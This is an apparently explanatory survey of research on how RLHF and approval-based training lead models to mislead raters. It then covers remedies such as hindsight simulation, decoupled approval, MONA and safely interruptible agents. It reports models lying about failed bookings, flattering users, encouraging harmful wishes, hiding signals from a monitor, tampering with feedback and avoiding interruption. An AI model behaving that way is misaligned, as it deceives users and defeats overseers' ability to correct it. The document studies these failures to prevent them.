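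A repeat of the question-task training with general preferences used a newer model that could take in the whole passage and reason before answering, and the reward model received the passage too. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it slipped from about 52% to 50%. When the passages were cut again but the newer model was kept, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on the choice of model as well as on the missing text.

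*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes the original team's reply. They argue that popular training software often cuts long inputs short, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check a long document either. They also accept that people may disagree about the line between intended and unintended deception.

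I don't think this experiment measures what happens at a leading AI company, since a company that noticed such faults would surely correct them.

The critics' corrections make the study a poor guide to ordinary training. But real people did approve more wrong answers, and the critics did not repeat that part of the study or rerun the programming task. The cuts affected about a third of the programming problems, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if they explained most of the effect on that task. Reward models and raters that cannot check an answer may also become more common as models take on harder work.

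A model can also learn to mislead when it has the facts. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained small Llama models as shopping assistants. The assistant could see the features of three products, while the customer, played by a larger model, could see at most their prices. The customer might ask for a television with 8K resolution. They then chose a product or left, and rated the service without finding out whether the product was suitable. As training went on, customers' satisfaction rose but their actual benefit fell, eventually becoming so low that they would have done better to buy nothing.

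*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) then measured what these assistants told customers about the cheapest product. When the product lacked the desired feature, an assistant based on Llama 3 claimed that it had the feature 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the assistant had no information about the feature, the same claim rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Its answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that it had become less inclined to report the truth, but not much more confused about it. The missing passages cannot explain this result. Honest answers disappointed the customer, who had no way to check the assistant's claims before giving a rating.

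### Users who are easy to influence

Williams and colleagues studied feedback from users instead of hired raters. They started with a small Llama 3 model that already had safety training, let it talk to simulated users, and repeatedly trained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking task, the reservation tool failed, but the user couldn't see this. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from travelling. In conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage harmful wishes when users wanted encouragement. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family also developed such behaviour.

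Most real users would not reward a chatbot for supporting an addiction, so Williams and colleagues also trained a model on a mixed population in which only 2% of users would. The model learned to recognise these users from clues in the conversation and encouraged their addictions, while giving the other users sensible advice. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, it did no worse than the model they started with. An average over all users can therefore look reassuring even when a few get very bad advice.

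The task about risky decisions comes closest to showing a model changing its rater's later state. The user was unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a drug, and the model learned to make the user more likely to do it by leaving out the drawbacks. Simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and gave better ratings later in the conversation. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, but it was too unstable to produce significantly more harm than training over one or two. The evidence that models learn to mislead a rater immediately is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they learn to influence a rater's later ratings over a long conversation.

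Simulated users are a weakness of the whole study. The *PRISM-X* experiment found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while real people were less sycophantic than the models. When a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so in its next reply, the opposite of what happened with real people. Simulated users could make influence look easier than it is, but they could also miss how real users and models reinforce each other's sycophancy.

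Williams and colleagues tried two ways to fix the problem. First, they added conventional safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also had another model discard harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about reservations and instead steered users away from booking, which the judge was less likely to notice.

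### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, something similar to the milder cases happened in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

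OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that may have combined to cause this. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but can favour agreeable answers. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse.

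This is the best evidence from a real product, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because OpenAI changed several other things in the same update. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment, and nothing in it suggests that the model had learned to make users give higher ratings in future. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which is consistent with a model that had only learned to write answers people liked at the time.

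OpenAI's checks before release also relied too much on users' approval. The company gave the update to a small group of users, whose ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. If users tend to reward flattery, such a test will probably miss the problem that their approval caused in training. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Users could give an answer a thumbs-down but could not block it, so the flattery continued until people at the company intervened.

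### Giving approvers better information

The most direct remedy is to help raters recognise a bad answer. In the antibiotics example, the same training that raised agreement to 76% would have lowered it to 5% if the raters had preferred the correction. The rerun of the passage experiment also supports this remedy, because the model became much more accurate when it and its reward model could see the text. Helping raters is harder when they must judge a long program or a scientific argument that takes an expert days to check.

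AI could help the rater by breaking a task into smaller parts, writing tests for a program, criticising an answer or debating another model in front of the rater. Wen and colleagues list these methods but note that researchers had rarely tested them on the kind of subtle errors that mislead people. Replacing the rater with an AI judge is cheaper, but Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the reward then inherits the judge's biases and blind spots, and that the model in training can learn to cater to them. The judge that failed to notice users being steered away from bookings had such a blind spot.

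Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead of the rater. Their method subtracts a penalty for agreement from the reward. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic, while changing the result as little as possible. The method requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and it only prevents an increase in sycophancy, so a model that was already sycophantic could stay that way.

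Another approach is to ask for approval later. The shopping assistants misled customers because the customers rated them before discovering what they had bought. Liang and colleagues compare two estimates of how well a purchase will turn out:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[\,U(s)\,], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}[\,U(s)\,]$$

In both, $U(s)$ is the benefit to the customer if the facts are $s$. Foresight uses the customer's beliefs $b$ after the conversation, which the assistant can change. Hindsight uses the predictions $w$ of a separate simulation that need not take the conversation into account. Suppose a television is worth 1 to the customer if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. If the assistant convinces the customer that the chance of 8K is 90% when it is really 10%, foresight gives 0.8 and hindsight gives −0.8, so exaggerating the product's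 quality doesn't help the assistant under hindsight.

The paper's method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, therefore shows the rater a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. In a study with 200 people, customers gave similar satisfaction ratings immediately after the conversation, averaging 3.69 out of 5 for an assistant trained this way and 3.74 for a conventionally trained one. After buyers learned whether their product was suitable, the averages were 3.71 and 2.65. The regret rate was 23% with hindsight training and 64% without it.

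Shopping suits this method because buyers can quickly find out whether they got what they wanted. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages. Hindsight in the human study was also incomplete, because people who bought nothing learned nothing more about the products. An assistant that wrongly talked someone out of a purchase might still get a good rating, much as the booking assistant did.

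The important consequences of personal advice may take months to appear. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that ratings from a single session miss harms such as growing dependence, and cite experiments in which sycophantic models made people more dependent and less inclined to act for others' benefit. They want companies to offer an optional mode designed to improve users' long-term well-being, measured by things like regret and progress towards goals. But it is hard to tell which of many conversations led to an improvement, and ratings of each reply are much easier to collect.

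Longer-term feedback also brings back the incentive to change the user, which single ratings mostly avoid. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A chatbot could increase that satisfaction by giving advice that turns out well, but also by lowering the user's expectations or making them reluctant to manage without it. Hindsight exposes a false claim about a television because the buyer can look at the screen, but it offers less protection if months of conversation have changed what the user wants.

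## Can approval guide an agent without becoming a prize to be won?

An agent that earns reward for approval can gain by misleading the approver or forging approval. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an agent that would use approval to choose its actions without trying to obtain that approval. Similar training methods have since removed much of the incentive to act now to gain approval later. They do far less to discourage actions that win immediate approval by looking better than they are.

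### What the approver would say

In Christiano's text, which appears as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, the agent estimates how highly the approver would rate each available action after considering it at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\, \mathbb{E}[\,V(a)\,]$$

Here $V(a)$ is the approver's rating of action $a$ on reflection. If the agent could answer questions in ordinary language, its designers might define $V$ by asking it how good the approver would call the action, on a scale from 0 to 1, if they understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Usually nobody asks the real approver, so one person can oversee many agents, and the imagined approver can have more time, computing power and help than a real one.

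Suppose the agent that maintains a database predicts how an approver who understood the situation would rate three options: 0.8 for the safe repair, 0.5 for the risky repair, and 0.1 for the risky repair with a misleading report. It chooses the safe repair. The misleading report might persuade the real approver to give 0.9, but the agent chooses by the predicted ratings. The report is part of the action being rated, and an informed approver would know it was misleading. Forging a yes or removing the approver would be equally pointless, because neither changes the rating an informed approver would give.

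Christiano also expected mistakes in this design to do less harm than mistakes in an agent's goals. If the approver judged actions carelessly, the agent would behave carelessly too, but it would have no reason to hide the problem unless the approver happened to rate hiding it highly.

The rating scale still has to be chosen carefully. In one of Christiano's examples, the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the approver knows whether it will. If the approver always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so the agent drives. Christiano suggests ratings that reflect how bad each outcome would be. If staying put when the bridge is safe earned 0.995, for instance, the agent would stay put.

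### Where the hypothetical rating comes from

The agent has to predict the approver's ratings, and some of its predictions will be wrong. If it chooses the action with the highest predicted rating out of thousands, it is likely to choose one that its model overrates. The approver's own mistakes cause the same problem. Christiano proposed using approval to choose the agent's internal steps as well, so that it would never search for actions that exploit a mistake. But the agent would then have to predict ratings for those steps, which may only move the errors from its actions to its internal steps.

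A more basic difficulty is that a real system has to learn what the approver would say from what the approver has said. In Christiano's version, the approver can enter a rating for any action at any time, including afterwards, and the agent predicts what that rating would be. Christiano thought such an agent would make no effort to manipulate the ratings. That seems too optimistic if people enter them after the action has taken effect. If a misleading report would sway the person, an accurate prediction of the rating will reflect that influence, and sending the report may be the action with the highest predicted rating. Christiano noted that the prediction depends on the agent's own behaviour, and would not have used this version where the stakes were high.

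Even an imagined approver has to be told what the proposed action is. If the action is a long plan or a long piece of text, some versions of it may persuade a reader for bad reasons, and an agent that compares enough versions may find one. If only the imagined approver reads that version, it doesn't harm the real approver, but the agent still carries out a bad plan. Short, simple actions make this less likely.

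The design also limits the agent to actions its approver can recognize as good. In chess, it would play the moves the approver considers good, even if it could find better ones. Christiano hoped to raise this limit gradually, with agents advising the approver or serving as approvers for their more capable successors. He also wondered whether anyone could build a capable agent of this kind without creating parts inside it that pursue their own goals, and thought this was probably the most important question to settle.

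### TAMER and COACH

Researchers were already training agents on people's judgments of single actions. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published the best-known method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), in 2008. A trainer watches the agent and gives positive or negative feedback as it acts. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) describes TAMER as learning to predict this feedback and then choosing the action with the highest prediction in each state. This is close to Christiano's rule, except that the trainer actually gives ratings.

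TAMER treats each rating as a judgment of the action's long-term consequences. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) explains that a person watching the agent has some idea of where its behaviour leads, so the feedback already reflects whether the behaviour is good in the long run. The agent therefore does not need to add up later ratings, and the original TAMER is myopic, with a discount factor of 0.

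Adding up the ratings can do harm. Suppose a trainer gives 1 point for every sensible step a robot takes towards its charger. A robot that maximises the total would prefer a sensible route of ten steps to one of five, while a myopic robot has no reason to prolong the trip. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a later variant, VI-TAMER, that sets the discount factor close to 1 and seeks the largest total of predicted feedback. This gives the agent a reason to steer towards situations where the trainer tends to give high ratings.

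Myopic training works only if the trainer thinks ahead. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* compares several methods in a 10-by-10 grid under three kinds of simulated feedback. TAMER did badly when the feedback covered only the immediate reward, presumably because the feedback then gave it no guidance toward a distant goal. Ordinary Q-learning, which adds up later rewards, coped with all three kinds. Human trainers also tire and make mistakes, so their foresight is never perfect.

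COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) takes a slightly different view of what people mean by their feedback. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) proposes that it resembles the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state. A trainer might praise a dog for sitting on the first day and take it for granted a month later. COACH can then use the feedback directly to change the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) gives the update as

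$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, f_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and $f_t$ is −1, 0 or 1. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction in which to move those numbers to make action $a$ more likely, so praise moves the policy that way and criticism moves it back. Because people take a moment to react, the algorithm also credits each piece of feedback to a slightly earlier action.

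An older method with the same name learns from corrections instead of verdicts. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) explains that the method uses no reward. The trainer's corrections change the policy directly, and a second model predicts those corrections to set the size of each change.

### Rating one action and taking another

In TAMER and the later COACH, the rating arrives after the action, so the agent can still gain from an action that alters the rating it receives, even with a discount factor of 0. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) first consider having the agent describe each action to a person, who would rate it before the agent carried it out. The person could also block actions with low ratings. But the agent would have to wait for a person at every step, so they look for a way to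 get the same protection with ratings that arrive later.

In their method, decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out the first, $a$, and asks the approver about the second, $k$. Training then changes the probability of $k$ according to the rating that comes back:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\big(c_{s'} + \delta(s,k)\big)\, g_k, \qquad g_k = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

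Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the policy's numbers, $g_k$ is the direction that makes $k$ more likely, $\alpha$ sets the size of the change and $\delta(s,k)$ is the approver's true rating of $k$. The corruption $c_{s'}$ is whatever amount the executed action has added to the rating that the agent sees, by leading to the state $s'$. The corruption depends on $a$, but training reinforces $k$. Averaged over many draws, its effect on the policy is

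$$\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\sum_k \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) \;=\; \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) \;=\; 0$$

The corruption factors out because $a$ and $k$ are independent, and the sum on the right is always 1, so its gradient is zero. A bonus given equally to every rated action therefore cannot make one more probable than another.

Uesato and colleagues give a small example with two actions. The approver rates the good action 1 and the tampering action 0, but tampering adds 10 to the rating that the agent sees. In ordinary approval training, the good action gets a reward of 1 and tampering gets 10, so the agent learns to tamper. If the agent instead draws the action it takes and the action it asks about independently, and tampers half the time, tampering adds an average of 5 to the rating of either action. The good action then averages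 6 and tampering averages 5. The good action stays 1 point ahead on average however often the agent tampers. In 100 runs of each method, the decoupled policy favoured the good action more than 80% of the time in 95 runs, and the ordinary policy did so in none.

The action taken and the action rated can easily stop being independent. Uesato and colleagues also built a version that uses Q-learning, which learns a value for every action. In periods when that agent favours tampering, tampering is more often both the action taken and the action rated, so the two become linked over the course of training. The agent reliably favoured the good action in 98% of runs with a correction for this link, and in 15% without it.

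The proof holds only if corruption adds the same amount whichever action the approver is rating. Some restriction on corruption is necessary, since an agent that always saw the same rating would learn nothing. But real corruption is often selective, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. They call an action self-aggrandising if it specifically raises its own ratings. In the two-action example, suppose tampering adds its 10 points only when the approver is rating tampering. If the agent tampers half the time, ratings of tampering average 5 and those of the good action average 1, so training increases tampering. If it tampers less than a tenth of the time, the average for tampering falls below 1 and training reduces it. Decoupling may therefore preserve good behaviour in an agent that rarely tampers but fail to correct one that already tampers often.

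Persuasion often raises the ratings of some actions but not others, and decoupling would not cancel that effect. For example, a report could convince the approver that risky repairs are safe, which would raise the ratings of risky repairs. Decoupling would cancel the effect of a report that made the approver more cheerful, because that would raise all ratings.

### The Unlock Door experiment

Uesato and colleagues tested these methods in a simulated 3D world in which an agent collects apples. In the main task, Unlock Door, small apples are worth 1 point, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. The agent's feedback passes through objects in this world that the agent can disturb. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

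A neural network trained on the true rewards stood in for the approver. It made no attempt to mark tampering down.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval with policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval with policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
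| Ordinary training on true rewards the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows how often an agent disturbs the feedback by accident, when it has nothing to gain from doing so. Decoupled approval matched that rate. Myopic optimisation by itself brought tampering down to 18%, which is most of the improvement. The myopic agent tampered only when the objects happened to lie on its route.

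The detector shows a risk of putting a check inside the reward. It subtracted points in proportion to the estimated probability of tampering and ended the episode once that probability passed one half. It caught every episode with tampering when tested on an ordinary agent that had not trained against it. An agent that did train against it eventually learned to tamper undetected in 46% of episodes. The difference between 78% and 84% is probably noise, because ordinary agents varied by about 20 points between runs, but the penalty didn't solve the problem.

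In a second task, the approver had learned to disapprove of tampering. All the myopic agents tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling, while the ordinary agent tampered in 68%. Decoupling therefore matters most when the approver cannot recognise tampering and the agent's normal path passes close to an opportunity to tamper.

The agent could corrupt a rating on its way from the approver but couldn't flatter or mislead the approver, so the experiment tests forged ratings, not influence. Decoupling is also more demanding for a human approver, who has to judge actions that nobody will carry out. The agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. Uesato and colleagues point out that descendants of TAMER and COACH learned simple Minecraft levels and an Atari bowling game from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, so training with far less feedback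 may be possible.

### MONA

A team at Google DeepMind took up the myopic part of this approach and tried it on language models. Its method, *MONA*, is short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its own reward plus everything expected to follow. MONA replaces everything that follows with a rating:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\,\big(r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)\big)$$

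The first term, $r^I$, is the immediate reward. The second, $r^A$, is the approver's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The trainers split each recorded episode into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and train on every step as though it were a complete episode. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only those whose individual steps the approver considers promising.

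The team targets multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent earns an undeserved reward through two or more steps that only work together. An early step might look harmless but make a later check easier to cheat. The approver may never notice the early step, so penalising it is not a reliable defence.

The incentive theorem follows from the path test for influence diagrams. Under MONA, the only rewards that count for an action are $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$ from the same step. The agent therefore has a control incentive on those two rewards, including the approval it is about to receive, and on the state they depend on, but not on anything later.

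The three experiments gave MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same feedback at every step. The two methods differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model rewarded the tests for being correct but didn't check whether they covered the whole problem. The agent with ordinary training learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent received less measured reward but wrote better programs. The team had to tell both agents to act as bad programmers at the start, because the model was already too good at such problems to learn from the training. They suspect that this instruction affected what the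 agents explored.

The second experiment used invented loan applications. The agent summarised each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The team had biased the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With 1 point for a match and −1 for a mismatch, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent exceeded that score with almost no penalties. When the team changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's performance collapsed, so its summaries must have been conveying nationality. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the change did not affect its score.

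The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce hidden signals, but it doesn't show that the monitor caused them. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's term, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still concealed it. The team's explanation is that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, took place on a small grid. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, where a camera detects it and ends the episode. An agent that interferes with the camera first can push in a second box and score twice. Agents that planned only one step ahead did not learn to do this, while those with longer horizons did. In one test, the team started with a policy that always cheated, and MONA removed the cheating in about as many steps as it took to train an agent from scratch.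 MONA had therefore changed which behavior training rewards, not only which behavior the agent tried. However, the approval ratings in this experiment were unusually reliable, because the team calculated them from a policy that already behaved as intended.

### Approval that depends on results

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In a variation on the loan experiment, a separate model that stayed fixed during training made the final decision from each summary, and the team used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. Reward hacking returned, with nationality again affecting the decisions, even though the agent trained on only one step. The approval now measured the result of the summary, so the summaries that earned the most approval were those that led the other model to the rewarded answer.

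*MONA* therefore recommends rating an action by how sensible it seems beforehand, without looking at what it leads to. It ranks six sources of approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The approver asks whether the action would help if they had to finish the task themselves | Rejects good actions that the approver could not follow up |
| The approver predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | Depends on how well the approver understands the action |
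| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the estimate | May correctly predict a high reward that comes from a hack |
| The approver finishes the task in a simulator and sees the result | The agent may steer the approver into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Hacks that work in the simulator earn approval |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | Equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning |

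The main experiments used the second source. The third shows that a more capable approver is not always safer. Traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and forecast a high reward, and their forecast would then reward hiding it. An approver needs to predict what people would want, which is harder than predicting the reward.

This advice conflicts with the hindsight ratings that made shopping assistants more honest. *MONA* accepts that such ratings address deception within a single step, but argues that showing approvers the outcome makes hacks spread over several steps possible. The ratings worked for the shopping assistants, which could not easily fake the outcome of a purchase. In the loan experiment, the outcome measure was itself wrong, and any method that tied approval to it passed the error on to the agent. Whether approvers should see the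 outcome probably depends on whether the agent can affect how people will measure it.

### What the agent gives up

A MONA agent can become better than its approver, but only in a limited way. The team proves that if the approval accurately predicts how well an expert would do after each possible action, the resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the expert, because at every step it picks the best action for an expert to continue from. They also prove that the policy would be optimal if the approval perfectly predicted how well the best possible play would do after each action. Both proofs measure success by the given reward, so if that reward favours blocking a camera, an approver who predicted it perfectly would approve of blocking the camera.

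MONA's main drawback is that the agent can miss good ideas the approver doesn't recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a match that included a move leading players first took for a blunder. Human approvers would have rated the move badly, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. The reward in Go is exact, so the surprising strategy was a good one. With a flawed reward, a surprising strategy might be brilliant or a hack, and the approver may be unable to tell which. *MONA* treats this as a trade-off, and in 2025 it did not recommend the method for the systems of the time, whose mistakes people could usually still detect and correct.

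Designers can choose a point in between by letting the agent count rewards from the next few steps and using approval to account for anything later. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon made the agent more capable when approval was unreliable, but it also made cheating more likely. Even with very noisy approval, some horizons gave good performance without cheating, though outside a toy environment nobody would know in advance which ones.

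Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried to replace the ideal approver with a learned one. Heath first checked the original result against DeepMind's released data. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%. This check confirms the published comparison but involved no new training.

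Heath's own runs used two simple classifiers. One predicted how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour, the other how likely it was to belong to cheating, and the difference served as the approval. The best of these agents never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. An agent that can hardly push a box into a hole has little chance to cheat, so, as Heath says, this one may have avoided cheating only because it had not learned much. The classifiers also needed examples of cheating to learn from, whereas MONA is attractive because the approver need not know what the cheating looks like. It is still unknown whether a realistic, learned approver can keep both the safety and the skill.

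### Manipulation within one step

MONA cannot prevent sycophancy, because an agent can be sycophantic in a single answer. In the programming experiment, too, an agent could, in a single step, have written a program that passed its tests without solving the problem.

Much therefore depends on how long a step is. In *MONA*, a step ends when the agent receives a reward or some response that it could react to, so a single step might be one click or an answer several pages long. *MONA* advises designers to make each step small enough that the approver can judge it accurately and that it can't do unacceptable harm by itself. The paper concedes that this could be a severe restriction for a very capable agent, and nobody knows how short the steps would have to be. Letting the agent explain its action before the rating may help the approver understand it, but the paper warns that this also gives the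 agent another chance to persuade.

The theorem does not guarantee good behaviour either. A myopic agent may carry out the first half of a hack because that half happens to earn approval, and then be able to carry out the second. A model may also have picked up aims from other parts of its training and pursue them over many steps, even though MONA gives it no reward for doing so.

Other work confirms that models can exploit approval of individual steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained models with a learned judge that scored each step of a solution. When the reward included the average step score, the models produced more and more steps, and their reward kept rising. With a different reward formula, they put the whole solution into one step.

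In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), an agent learning to edit videos was rewarded for its final result and, by a judge, for its individual turns. After 30 rounds of training, the judge's scores were still rising while the results got worse. The agent kept gathering evidence, and 44.1% of its attempts ran out of room before it delivered anything, compared with 0.3% when only the final result was rewarded. Neither paper tested MONA's combination of myopic training and foresighted approval, but both show that a judge's scores for single steps can also become a target.

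The video researchers solved their problem by phasing out the judge's reward between rounds 20 and 30 and training on results alone after that. In three kinds of task, the agent then did about as well as one trained only on results, and in a fourth it improved considerably more. This approach is the opposite of MONA's advice, but it is reasonable where the result is hard to fake. If the agent can tamper with how the result is measured, phasing out the judge's reward would restore the incentive that myopic training removes.

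## If a veto only blocks actions, does the agent learn to avoid it?

A gate that only blocks actions still lowers the agent's return, as in the drone example, because a blocked action earns nothing. Whether training teaches the agent to avoid that loss depends on the learning algorithm. Some algorithms calculate returns as if the agent's chosen action always goes ahead, so getting round the gate doesn't increase the calculated return. Others include what happened after the gate stepped in, and agents trained that way have learned to disable an off switch. Today's language-model agents are probably trained in the second way.

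### Interruptions that change the lesson

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying earns 1 point because it matters more, and sorting earns 0.6. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns 0. If we ignore the walk to the door, carrying earns 0.5 on average, so a robot that learns from its total reward will stay indoors. The person only meant to get the robot out of the rain, but the shutdowns also taught it to prefer sorting.

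Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward describes the task correctly, and they look for a way to keep interruptions from changing what the robot learns. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, not as an event in the warehouse. In state $s$, the robot chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

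Here $\pi$ is the robot's own policy and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the imposed one, such as standing still. $I(s)$ indicates which situations call for an interruption, and $\theta_t$ limits the probability that the interruption takes effect at time $t$.

An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still tends towards the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again, so that it doesn't learn to avoid or seek interruptions. This is a stronger property than interruptibility. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that designers can make any policy interruptible by applying an interruption operator to it, but doing so may change the policy that the agent learns.

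The factor $\theta_t$ is needed because the agent has to keep trying every action to learn its value. If an operator stopped a robot at the same spot every time, the robot would never learn what lay beyond that spot. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let $\theta_t$ rise gradually towards 1. Under one schedule that satisfies their proof, an interruption that should happen fails with probability $c/\ln t$ after $t$ steps, where $c$ is at most 1. With $c = 1$, about 7% would still fail after a million steps. A smaller $c$ makes failures rarer but gives the agent less experience of the blocked actions. This is a drawback for a veto meant to prevent serious harm, because the guarantee relies on some forbidden actions going ahead.

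### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and a similar method called Sarsa both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step they move that estimate part of the way towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

Sarsa and Q-learning both compute a learning target by adding the reward just received, $r$, to the estimated value of an action in the next state, $s'$. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, $a_{\text{next}}$, while Q-learning uses the best available action, whether or not the agent takes it. If an operator interrupts the agent in $s'$, the resulting loss therefore lowers Sarsa's target but not Q-learning's.

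Orseau and Armstrong show the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning using an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay for 0.9 points a step or move to the second state for 1 point. In the second state it can earn another point, but an operator may interrupt it, in which case it gets nothing for that step. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 in total and staying is worth 1.8. If at least half the interruptions take effect, moving is worth no more than 1.75. Sarsa learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning still values moving at 2.

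"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, in which the update target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed. The paper also proves that small modifications can make even an idealised agent, which could learn any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, safely interruptible. This is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must learn to resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its reward. The paper leaves open whether the same is possible for methods that adjust the policy directly, which include the usual training of language models.

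### Proposed and executed actions

Langlois and Everitt extend this analysis from interruptions to any gate. They name their model, with its added probability $P_A$ that an action goes ahead, the modified-action Markov decision process. They call the agent's policy $\pi$ the virtual policy, because it only proposes actions. The empirical policy describes the actions that are executed:

$$\dot\pi(a \mid s) = P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

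When the operator refused a strike that the drone would have chosen with probability 0.6, the virtual policy still gave firing a probability of 0.6, but the empirical policy gave it 0. The two policies are the same without a gate, and several standard definitions of the best policy agree. Adding a gate can make those definitions disagree, so it matters which one an algorithm uses.

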